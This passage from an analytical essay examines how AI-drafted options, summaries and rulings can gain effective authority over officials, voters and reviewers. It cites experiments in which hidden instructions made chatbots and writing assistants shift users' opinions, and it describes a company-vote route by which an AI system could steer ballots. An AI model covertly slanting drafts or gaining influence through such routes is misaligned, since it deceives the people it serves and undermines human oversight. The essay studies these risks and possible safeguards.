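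The Idaho and Utah statutes do not mention voting or public office and have little effect on either. Personhood has never been enough for political rights. Companies have long been legal persons but cannot sit in a legislature, and in 1875 the US Supreme Court held that Virginia Minor, who was both a person and a citizen, had no constitutional right to vote because citizenship did not confer one. Personhood may matter more for campaign spending. American companies can spend freely on election campaigns, and an AI system that could own property might claim the same freedom.

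These laws also don't prevent candidacies like Miller's, since Miller was a person. In Albania, the finding that Diella was not a person helped the government, because it meant the eligibility rules were not at issue in the case. Legislators who want to keep AI out of office would do better to say that only a human may hold the office, exercise its powers or use its title.

### Votes that belong to companies

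The people who cast ballots have always been human, but not everyone entitled to a vote has been. Defenders of human-only elections are therefore only partly right when they say that voters have always been human.

In the City of London, the capital's financial district, firms help elect the local council. Each qualifying firm appoints voters according to the size of its workforce. A firm with up to nine workers appoints one voter, and a firm with fifty appoints ten, plus one more for every further fifty workers. The appointed voters must be human adults who meet nationality conditions. They vote by secret ballot, so the firm cannot check how they voted.

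Some Delaware towns let companies and trusts themselves vote. In Fenwick Island, an entity that owns property can vote in town elections through a human who holds its power of attorney. In a 2018 referendum in Newark, a larger Delaware city, one man voted 31 times on behalf of 31 companies. The city later ended the practice. In Hong Kong, some companies and associations also help elect members of the territory's legislature, each through a human "authorised representative".

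A company vote is probably the easiest way for an AI system to gain something close to its own vote without any change in the law. The owner of a beach house could transfer it to a company whose founding agreement commits the manager to follow an AI system's recommendations. Under rules like Fenwick Island's, a human would still hand in the ballot, but as the company's agent she would be expected to vote as instructed. The company could not rely on this in the City of London, where its appointee could vote against the AI's recommendation.

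## How the drafter of the options influences the decision

Most officials who work from someone else's draft can reject it, unlike a company manager who has agreed in advance to vote as an AI system recommends. The drafter can still influence these officials by choosing which options they see, which is called agenda-setting. The standard model of agenda-setting comes from research on local spending votes in the 1970s.

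### Take it or leave it

In some American states, residents vote on the budget of their local schools. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled such a vote, in which an official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level already set by law. In Oregon, a formula based on the district's 1916 spending determined that level. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer wants as large a budget as possible, perhaps out of a sincere belief in education.

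Suppose the model has one decision-maker, a minister who wants to spend 50 on a programme that now receives 30, while the drafter of the proposal wants 100. The minister dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If she can only say yes or no, she will accept any increase up to 70, because 70 is as far from 50 as 30 is. A drafter who knows this proposes 70 and gets it. If the programme now receives only 10, she will accept up to 90. For any current spending between 0 and 50, the drafter gets 100 minus that amount.

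A worse fallback therefore strengthens the drafter. Romer and Rosenthal reached the odd conclusion that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them. In the example, a law that let the drafter spend 30 rather than 10 without permission would lower the final figure from 90 to 70. The drafter's advantage disappears once the status quo reaches 50. If the programme already receives 60, the minister rejects every increase and spending stays at 60.

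The minister's decision constrains the drafter, who would otherwise choose 100. But an outcome of 70 leaves the minister no better off than if nobody had proposed anything, so the drafter gets the whole benefit of the change.

If the minister can amend the proposal freely, she will change the figure to 50, her preferred figure, whatever the drafter wrote. In practice, amending takes work, and if she dislikes that work as much as being 8 away from her preferred figure, she will accept 58. Having the final say therefore protects a decision-maker only to the extent that she can tolerate what happens if she rejects the draft and can amend it without too much work. A judge who dislikes a draft opinion can write her own in a few days. A benefits officer with 400 drafts to clear can amend very few of them, and each one she rejects may leave a claimant waiting for money.

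The model assumes that the drafter knows exactly what the decision-maker will accept. A drafter who misjudges the minister and asks for 75 ends up with 30, so a drafter who is unsure has reason to be cautious. An AI system with access to an official's past decisions could probably estimate what the official will accept more accurately than most human drafters.

### Subtler ways to influence a choice

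The minister in the example at least knows that 50 is possible. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems can shape which options appear realistic before anyone chooses. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain effective authority while managers still formally sign off on the decisions.

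The simplest way for a drafter to influence a decision is to leave an option out. A minister who receives a paper offering 65, 75 and 90 may choose 65 and feel that she has been firm. She would not learn from the paper that the drafter had considered 50 and dropped it. She could discover the omission only through her own knowledge of the subject or from a second drafter who had not seen the first list.

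Order matters most when a group votes on options in pairs. Suppose three committee members rank three plans as ABC, BCA and CAB. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. If the chair puts A against B first and the winner against C, C wins. With the same preferences, starting with B against C makes A the winner, and starting with A against C makes B the winner. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reported that controlling the agenda alone seemed to be enough to control a group's decision within a range of circumstances, though the limits of that range were unknown. The order is at least visible, so a member who knows her colleagues' preferences can work out what another sequence would produce, and someone reading alone can ask for the list in a different order.

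A default is whatever happens if nobody chooses otherwise, such as the standard conditions already filled in on a draft bail order. An official reading the order can see the conditions but may not realise that the drafter had a choice about them. The official also has to think of a reason to drop a condition, but not to keep one.

Summaries are harder to check. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) measured how often a model's summary changed the framing of the original, for instance from positive to neutral. Most of the models did so in roughly 15% of cases, and one did so in 34.5%, but these were small or older models. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarising what members of the public had written on policy questions. The summaries of 1,000 people's opinions on tariffs represented those who thought they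 held a minority view less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was small but in the same direction for every model.

A reader cannot detect this kind of slant without returning to the original documents, and doing so for every summary would use up the time the summaries saved. Checking a random sample takes less time and could reveal a consistent slant, though it would miss most individual errors.

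Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information one receives. A judge who would have chosen a three-year sentence on her own might read a draft that proposes six, think it harsh, and settle on five. She cannot know what she would have chosen without the draft. Writing down her own figure before opening it would let her see how far she moved, but might not prevent the draft from influencing her.

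### Experiments with AI drafts and summaries

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants made an initial decision before consulting a chatbot. The researchers asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to act as a city's mayor and divide money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Participants then discussed their allocation with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to lean liberal, conservative or neither way. On average, Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points and gave veterans 5.5 points more, while Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points.

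About 54% of people who used a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and they were swayed about as much as those who did not. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from noticing it.

Suggested text can also influence what people argue. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text and had hidden instructions to favour one side. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting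 any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post leaned towards the assistant's side.

The participants' opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shifts were 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, which researchers usually call small. The larger shift would move someone from the middle of the control group to about its 59th percentile. That matters little for one essay but could decide a close vote. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant found its suggestions unbalanced, while 30% of those who disagreed with it did.

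A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2023 experiment, confirmed the effect with 2,582 participants (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In an experiment on standardised testing in schools, the assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words, so a record of accepted text would miss some of the influence.

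Officials more often receive a complete draft than a stream of suggestions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political questions. The participants then edited AI-written versions until these reflected their opinions. They changed the AI's text in 23% of cases and preferred it to their own in 63%. Readers who did not know how each paragraph was written rated the AI-assisted writers 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. Most of the writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme.

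Asking for light corrections does not reliably avoid the problem. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays on self-driving cars and found that the models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only grammar. One student had written that the advantages "do not outweigh the persistent cons". In the corrected version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. These were small, cheap models, and better ones may be more careful. Still, Quebec's guidelines allow judges to use AI to correct text they have written, and a judge who asked only for a grammar check might not think to reread her conclusion.

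*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on disputed health topics. A slanted AI summary moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation towards its slant. Summaries that stressed harms also changed support for policies, but the effect of those that stressed benefits was too small to distinguish from chance. Placing the summary at the top of the page rather than in the middle strengthened the effect on attitudes but not on policy support.

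A warning is the easiest remedy to apply, but studies disagree on whether it works. In the Williams-Ceci study, neither warning people before they wrote nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift. Röttger and colleagues tried a pop-up stating that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but it did not make writers edit more often. However, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that short warnings cut opinion change by 48% in two experiments with 3,208 people who talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A general warning worked about as well as one that also disclosed which way the chatbot would argue. Perhaps people can discount an argument when they know it comes from somebody else, but find that harder once it has become part of their own text. No experiment has yet tested that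 explanation directly. If it is right, a disclaimer at the top of an AI-drafted ruling will do little to reduce the draft's influence on the official who edits and signs it.

All these experiments used members of the public with little at stake, and most measured opinions immediately afterwards. Judges and senior officials know their subjects better, and expertise may give some protection against influence. Xu and colleagues found that summaries stressing benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the topic, but the pattern did not hold for summaries stressing harms.

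### Drafters without aims of their own

In most of these experiments, the researchers had introduced the slant themselves. A school superintendent wants a bigger budget, but an AI system that drafts benefit rulings may have no aims, and one could argue that it would then have no agenda to set.

What the minister will accept depends on her fallback, not on the drafter's motives. With a fallback of 30 she accepts anything between 30 and 70, and with a fallback of 10 anything between 10 and 90. A drafter with no aims would not raise its proposal from 70 to 90 because her fallback had become worse. But a draft skewed by accident will pass as easily as one skewed on purpose, and a worse fallback lets larger errors through.

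The evidence suggests that many accidental errors are not random. This makes them matter more, because random errors would roughly cancel out over many cases. Röttger and colleagues gave their models no political instructions, yet Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure, and no two models produced significant effects in opposite directions. The neutral chatbot that Fisher and colleagues used as a control moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the liberal side on some little-known topics. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-generated peer reviews at a leading AI conference scored papers a point higher on average and placed less weight on clarity and significance. Reviewers who delegate to AI may be more lenient anyway, so the AI may not account for the whole difference.

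The direction in which AI drafts lean varies with the task. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI made writers seem more extreme. But in a 100-person experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, essays by people who relied heavily on AI were nearly 70% more likely to remain neutral. An official therefore cannot correct for AI drafts by assuming they always lean the same way.

Leanings also add up when many officials use the same few models. Suppose 1,000 offices each have a human drafter whose proposals are typically 5 points too high or too low, independently of the others. The average error across the offices is then typically about 0.16 points. If all 1,000 use one AI system that leans 5 points upwards, the average error is 5 points. Human drafters are not fully independent, since many attended the same universities, and it is unclear how many officials share a model. But buying from several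 suppliers may help less if their models lean the same way.

A system with no aims of its own can also serve the aims of whoever configures it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) calls such a system "a perfect instrument" for the people who set its objectives, permitted actions and data sources. Jakesch and colleagues turned a general-purpose model into an advocate with only a sentence or two of hidden instructions. A minister who would be suspicious of a lobbyist's draft may not know who wrote the instructions for her own department's software.

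One advantage of a leaning that many offices share is that the supplier can measure it and correct it everywhere at once. Röttger and colleagues tried to remove the extremity that the models added. Telling the models to preserve the writer's position did not work. Generating several drafts and automatically selecting the one likely to distort the writer's position least cut the effect by 55%, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version to their own fell from 59% to 49%. A supplier that made this correction would therefore have a more faithful drafting tool, but fewer of its customers would like it.

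## Why human reviewers come to approve what they are given

A reviewer who suspects that a draft is slanted can look into the case herself. Checking takes effort, and she gains less from it the more reliable the drafter has been. In the 1990s, two economists worked out the consequences for managers and their staff.

### How much checking is worth the effort

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who recommends one. Each can put effort into learning how good the projects are. If the superior finds out, she picks the one she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommended. If she learns nothing, she approves the recommendation, because at least one of the other projects would be very bad for her and she cannot tell which. The paper calls this rubber-stamping, and in its model this is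 the best an uninformed superior can do.

The same model can describe an official who works from AI drafts. She learns the facts of a case independently with probability E, which depends on how hard she works. The AI has an informed proposal with probability e, and such a proposal suits her with probability a. A suitable decision is worth B to her. Her effort costs cE²/2, a simple version of the cost in the original model, so each further bit of checking costs more than the last. Her expected payoff is

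E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B − cE²/2.

The first term covers the cases in which she learns the facts, and the second covers those in which she relies on the AI and it serves her well. Checking a case helps only if the AI would otherwise have failed her, which happens with probability 1 − ae. Her payoff is therefore highest when

E = B(1 − ae)/c.

If B and c are both 1, a mediocre AI (e = 0.5, a = 0.6) gives an E of 0.70. She learns the facts herself in 70% of cases, and the AI's proposal settles only 15%. With an excellent AI (e = a = 0.95), E falls to about 0.10 and the AI's proposal settles 86% of cases. The law has not changed and she can still reject any draft, but most of the effective authority has moved to the AI. She also prefers this arrangement, since her payoff has risen from about 0.55 to 0.91.

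Overload has the same effect as a better drafter. Aghion and Tirole treat it as a rise in the cost of checking, c, and E halves when c doubles. They also find that subordinates of a busy superior show more initiative because they expect her to overrule them less often. This advantage hardly applies to software, which does not put less work into a draft when rejection is likely.

Suppose an update to the excellent AI then lowers a to 0.6 and nobody notices. The AI still has a proposal in 95% of cases, but four in ten of those proposals now don't suit the official. If she had noticed the change, she would have investigated 43% of cases, for a net payoff of about 0.66. Because she still investigates only 10%, she gets about 0.61. The difference looks small because her payoff includes the effort she saves by not checking, which doesn't benefit the people whose cases she decides. The share of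 cases that end in a suitable decision falls from 91% before the update to 75% if she notices the change and 61% if she doesn't.

She can discover the problem only in cases she investigates. She will now find about four unsuitable proposals per hundred cases, up from about one in two hundred, and she may put the first few down to bad luck. An official who still investigated 70% of cases would find 27 in the same hundred. A later failure takes longer to discover when the AI's record has been better. If e and a had both been 0.99 before the update, she would be investigating only 2% of cases and would find fewer than one unsuitable proposal per hundred cases.

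Even a tool with no good record can fail unnoticed. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not judge from them how the program performed overall, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

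### Following wrong advice

In the model, the official learns the truth whenever she investigates, but real reviewers sometimes follow a wrong recommendation even with contrary evidence in front of them. This tendency is called automation bias.

Many policies assume that human reviewers won't simply approve what they are given. Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Police in London, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system correct three times as often as they were.

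The best measurements come from medicine. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and twelve of the next forty were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82% to 46%. Real systems make far fewer errors than this one did, and no patient's health depended on the answers, so these figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a clinic, but they show that expertise gives only partial protection.

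Reviewers can also make mistakes because a machine fails to flag a problem. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases, deliberately chosen to include many AI errors, with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A benefits officer could similarly overlook a claimant's second illness if the draft didn't mention it.

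*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice left them less accurate than they were with none. The article also reports that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to check, as the effort model would predict. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

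Courtroom experiments are less informative. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) measured automation bias in parole decisions by how often participants agreed with the AI, so agreeing with good advice also counted as bias.

Human advice can cause the same problem. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, physicians received the same wrong advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. AI may differ in how much practice people get in relying on it. Spatola found that systems that give direct answers, rather than helping people think a problem through, were associated with growing reliance. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

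### Reviewers without time to read

Some reviewers have little choice about how much to check, because their employer limits their time. The American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a medical file. Software had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the account and said that these reviews took place after patients had received treatment.

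Courts can also be short of time, even when no AI is involved. When a debtor does not respond to a lawsuit, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which the court should grant only if the paperwork meets the legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff lawyers have about four minutes per file to check more than a dozen requirements, and the files average 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had law students recheck 188 judgments that the court had granted to companies that buy old debts. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have been for a smaller sum, and 32% contained errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the grounds studied, although it should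 have rejected six.

The creditor drafts these requests, and the debtor is usually absent, so nobody in the courtroom argues against the draft. The researchers expect filings to rise as debt buyers use AI to produce them, which would leave even less time to review each one.

Lack of time can also frustrate reviewers. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks and the AI's known weaknesses. That is probably a better use of the time, although reviewers who do this can miss errors they don't expect.

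### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who rarely works through a case unaided may become worse at it. If she does, learning the facts takes her longer, which raises c in the model. She then checks less and gets even less practice.

The main direct evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues. As Sánchez recounts, it followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist. The study compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

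The study had no control group, and AI may not have caused the drop in detection. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), noted that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived, so the doctors may simply have been busier. The Hospitalist reports that detection fell further in centres where it had started higher, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Chance could produce the same pattern, though, because a centre that has had an unusually good three months will tend to fall back towards its usual rate.

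Patients may still gain overall. In a separate randomised trial of 685 people, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A loss of unaided skill does little harm while the AI is running and working well. But it matters for a reserved decision, because the reviewer's job is to notice when the AI is wrong, which requires judging the case without it.

### When overriding makes decisions worse

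Making reviewers reject more drafts can make decisions worse. The AI system in the earlier example gets 20 of its 1,000 benefit rulings wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors corrects 16 of them. If she also wrongly overturns 5% of the 980 sound drafts, she adds 49 new errors, and the total rises from 20 to 53. With a system this accurate, she reduces the total only if she overturns fewer than about 1.6% of the sound drafts.

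Doctors have had similar difficulty using good advice. In a randomised trial of 50 physicians that Sánchez describes, those with access to OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not determine why the physicians failed to benefit. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. AI systems have improved greatly since GPT-4, which makes it harder for a doctor to know when to disagree.

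Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of more than 100 studies found that people and AI working together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) highlights one of its less intuitive results. When the AI outperformed the people, combining the two was less accurate than using the AI alone, but when it did not, combining them brought gains. Perhaps people who are good at a task are also better at judging which advice to take.

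Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which increased detention. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Some overrides may have been justified, since a judge can know things that the score leaves out, but the racial difference is hard to defend on that ground. Judges are also inconsistent when they decide without an algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that decisions vary enormously between asylum and immigration judges, even when cases are assigned at random.

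Human review sometimes works. Green mentions an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. It also matters how much harm each kind of mistake does. When the law students in the Los Angeles study worked without AI and rejected a claim because of problems with its dates, they were wrong 59% of the time. A debt buyer can usually correct and refile a claim that a court wrongly rejects, but a wrongly granted claim can cost someone part of their wages. Several mistaken rejections may therefore be acceptable if they prevent one wrongly granted claim.

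### Ways to make reviewers check

One remedy is to have the reviewer form a view before she sees the AI's answer. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document usually accept it. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved the result. In one of them, by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance.

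The greater drawback is time, since a reviewer who decides first does most of the work that the AI was supposed to save. An agency could keep reviewers in practice by requiring them to decide first on a random one in twenty files. But an official with 400 files a day would still spend nearly five hours on those 20 files if each took 14 minutes, the time the law students spent per case when rechecking the Los Angeles judgments.

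Making drafts easier to check has the best measured results. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that indicates whether a debt claim meets each legal requirement and links its answer to the relevant lines of the file. They tested it on 66 law students, half of whom reviewed cases without it. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, averaged across requirements, and took 26% less time. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but relied on some. The gains were largest where the work was searching many pages for a fact. On three such requirements, students with the assistant made about half as many errors or fewer. On the chain of ownership of the debt, which takes more reasoning to verify, both groups caught only half of the six defects.

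Such links differ from the explanations that policies often call for. A quotation from the file lets the reviewer verify a claim in seconds, while an explanation may only give her more persuasive text to assess. Green found that explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Even good links cannot lead the reviewer to a document that the AI overlooked.

Training appears to help less. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether physicians would have done worse without the course.

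Planted errors could measure reviewers' vigilance in ordinary work. Airport security software already occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a bag, then tells the screener whether she caught it. This is useful when real threats are rare, because people are then more likely to miss them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. An agency that planted four false drafts among the 400 an official reviews each day would have 80 results after a month. If she caught 60, the agency could estimate her detection rate at 75%, give or take ten points.

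In the effort model, planting errors in 1% of drafts would raise the share of cases the reviewer investigates only from about 10% to 11%, unless she faced consequences for missing one. The agency would benefit mainly by learning how well she checks, though only for the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant. It would need people to invent plausible errors and a way to stop any that she approved from taking effect.

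Audits of approved decisions can find errors, but they take a lot of time. Having three people read each of the 188 Los Angeles files took more than 130 hours, compared with about 12 hours for the court's own review at four minutes a case. Some agencies focus on disagreements instead, requiring reviewers to justify every override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent bad overrides, but it also makes approving a draft the easier choice. Auditing a random sample of approvals would take more time, but the agency would learn much more about what its reviewers miss.

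Limits on workload are necessary where reviewers have seconds per case, but they have less effect when the drafter is good. With e and a both at 0.95, halving the effort of checking raises the share of cases the official investigates from 10% to only 20%. Limits also cost a lot in salaries. Los Angeles sends up to 30,000 debt cases a year to its staff for review. At four minutes each, 30,000 cases take 2,000 hours, about one lawyer's working year. At 14 minutes each, they would take about 7,000 hours.

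### Testing the reviewers before adopting the AI

Green does not expect better training or design to solve the problem. He proposes "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all before relying on a person to catch its mistakes. The agency would first have to show in writing that the algorithm is trustworthy and suits the decision, and that people can oversee it. It would test their oversight in experiments, preferably with members of the public first and then with the officials who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model for a city is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to publish a report and get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

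This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and all three companies behind the technology blamed the officers. Under Green's scheme, the first question would be why the department had adopted a tool that its own chief said was wrong 96% of the time.

Green argues for the scheme but does not measure its effect, and it would delay useful systems along with bad ones. A test before launch would also assess reviewers while they are new to the AI and probably at their most alert. Spatola recommends testing whether they can still detect failures after repeated exposure, and an agency would have to repeat that test whenever the supplier changed the model. The elected body would also be reviewing a document drafted by someone else. City councillors who receive a long technical report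 from the department that wants the system have as much reason to approve it unread as an official who is handed a well-written ruling.

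## How the law tells a real decision from a signature

Testing reviewers before a system goes live does not help a claimant whose benefit an official has already refused. If she suspects that the official signed the refusal without reading it, she can challenge it on that ground only if the law treats this as a defect and she can prove it happened. American courts faced both problems in a dispute about livestock in the 1930s.

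### The Morgan cases

In June 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, signed an order capping what market agencies at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for buying and selling animals. An examiner had taken the testimony and an acting secretary had heard the lawyers' arguments. The order included the phrase "careful consideration of the entire record". The agencies brought fifty suits, alleging that Wallace had not heard or read any of the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

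The trial court struck out that allegation, but the Supreme Court restored it in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The statute required a "full hearing", and Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could take, sift and analyse the evidence, but Wallace himself had to "consider and appraise" the evidence behind his findings. Hughes also refused to treat the order's recital as conclusive, because an agency could then satisfy any procedural requirement just by saying it had.

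The rule covers trial-like proceedings, in which an official must base findings on evidence, but not ordinary executive decisions. Within those limits it adapts fairly well to AI. An official could probably use an AI summary as she would use a subordinate's, but she could not sign the findings without weighing the evidence for them.

The government had warned that such claims would force officials to explain in court how carefully they had thought. Wallace did have to testify. He said he had read parts of the bulky record, read the agencies' briefs and a transcript of the argument at home, and discussed the proposed findings with the officials who had prepared them. When the case returned in 1938, the US Supreme Court declined to discuss how much of the evidence he had examined. It voided the order because the agencies had never had a fair chance to learn and answer the government's case.

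Wallace then set new rates for the years in dispute, and the trial court let the market agencies question him about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled that the questioning was improper. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that nobody may question a judge this way about a judgment, and that courts owe government agencies similar respect.

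Under the 1936 ruling, an order's validity depends on what the official did with the evidence, but the 1941 ruling usually keeps the official, who is the best witness to that, from being questioned about it in court. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court allowed such questioning where an agency has made no formal findings, or after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". A claimant who suspects that the official ignored the file therefore often needs strong evidence of it before she may question the official. The restriction has a practical justification, because an official who decides 200 claims a day could not also testify about each one.

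Evidence of how an agency organises its work can show whether officials make the decisions issued in their names. In *KFC National Management Corp. v. NLRB* (1974), a federal appeals court learned that members of the National Labor Relations Board had given their assistants general authority to vote for them. The court found no evidence that members normally reviewed those votes, and it refused to enforce the Board's order. The voting arrangement allowed cases to be decided without any member considering them, so the judges did not have to ask what any member had thought. An agency's instructions for handling AI drafts could be the same kind of evidence.

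### A letter that was not a decision

Australian judges have considered whether an official who sends a computer-generated letter without reading it has made a decision. In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and he asked the office to waive the interest. An official named Celantano keyed some details into a template. The resulting letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43, interest included, if Pintarich paid by January 30. Celantano had not read the letter and had not meant to waive anything. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. In 2016 the office refused to waive more than a small part of the interest.

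AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) recounts that the first judge found no sign that the official had deliberated over the request. On appeal, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three Federal Court judges read the letter as Pintarich had, but two still ruled for the tax office. In their view, a decision generally requires a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so the office had made no decision that could bind it. Campbell's *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it saw too little prospect of success.

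The dissenting judge, Duncan Kerr, wrote that the expectation of a human mental process behind every decision "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. The majority thought such cases would be rare, but Kerr doubted it because of how much officials already depended on automated systems. Since 2016 the Australian government had been sending welfare recipients automated debt notices under a scheme known as Robodebt. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites the scheme as a documented case of automated decisions causing harm at scale without adequate legal control.

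The majority's test protected the agency in this case, although it sounds like a safeguard against unthinking approval. The tax office avoided being bound by its letter because its own official gave evidence that he had not thought about the matter. The stockyard agencies wanted comparable evidence from Wallace but could not use it. The rulings come from different countries, but an agency with the benefit of both could disown a letter favourable to a claimant because nobody had read it, while a claimant would struggle to prove the same about an unfavourable letter.

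### What the newer rules require

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions about individuals that are based "solely" on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit or a loan normally has such an effect. An organisation may make these decisions only if it needs to for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

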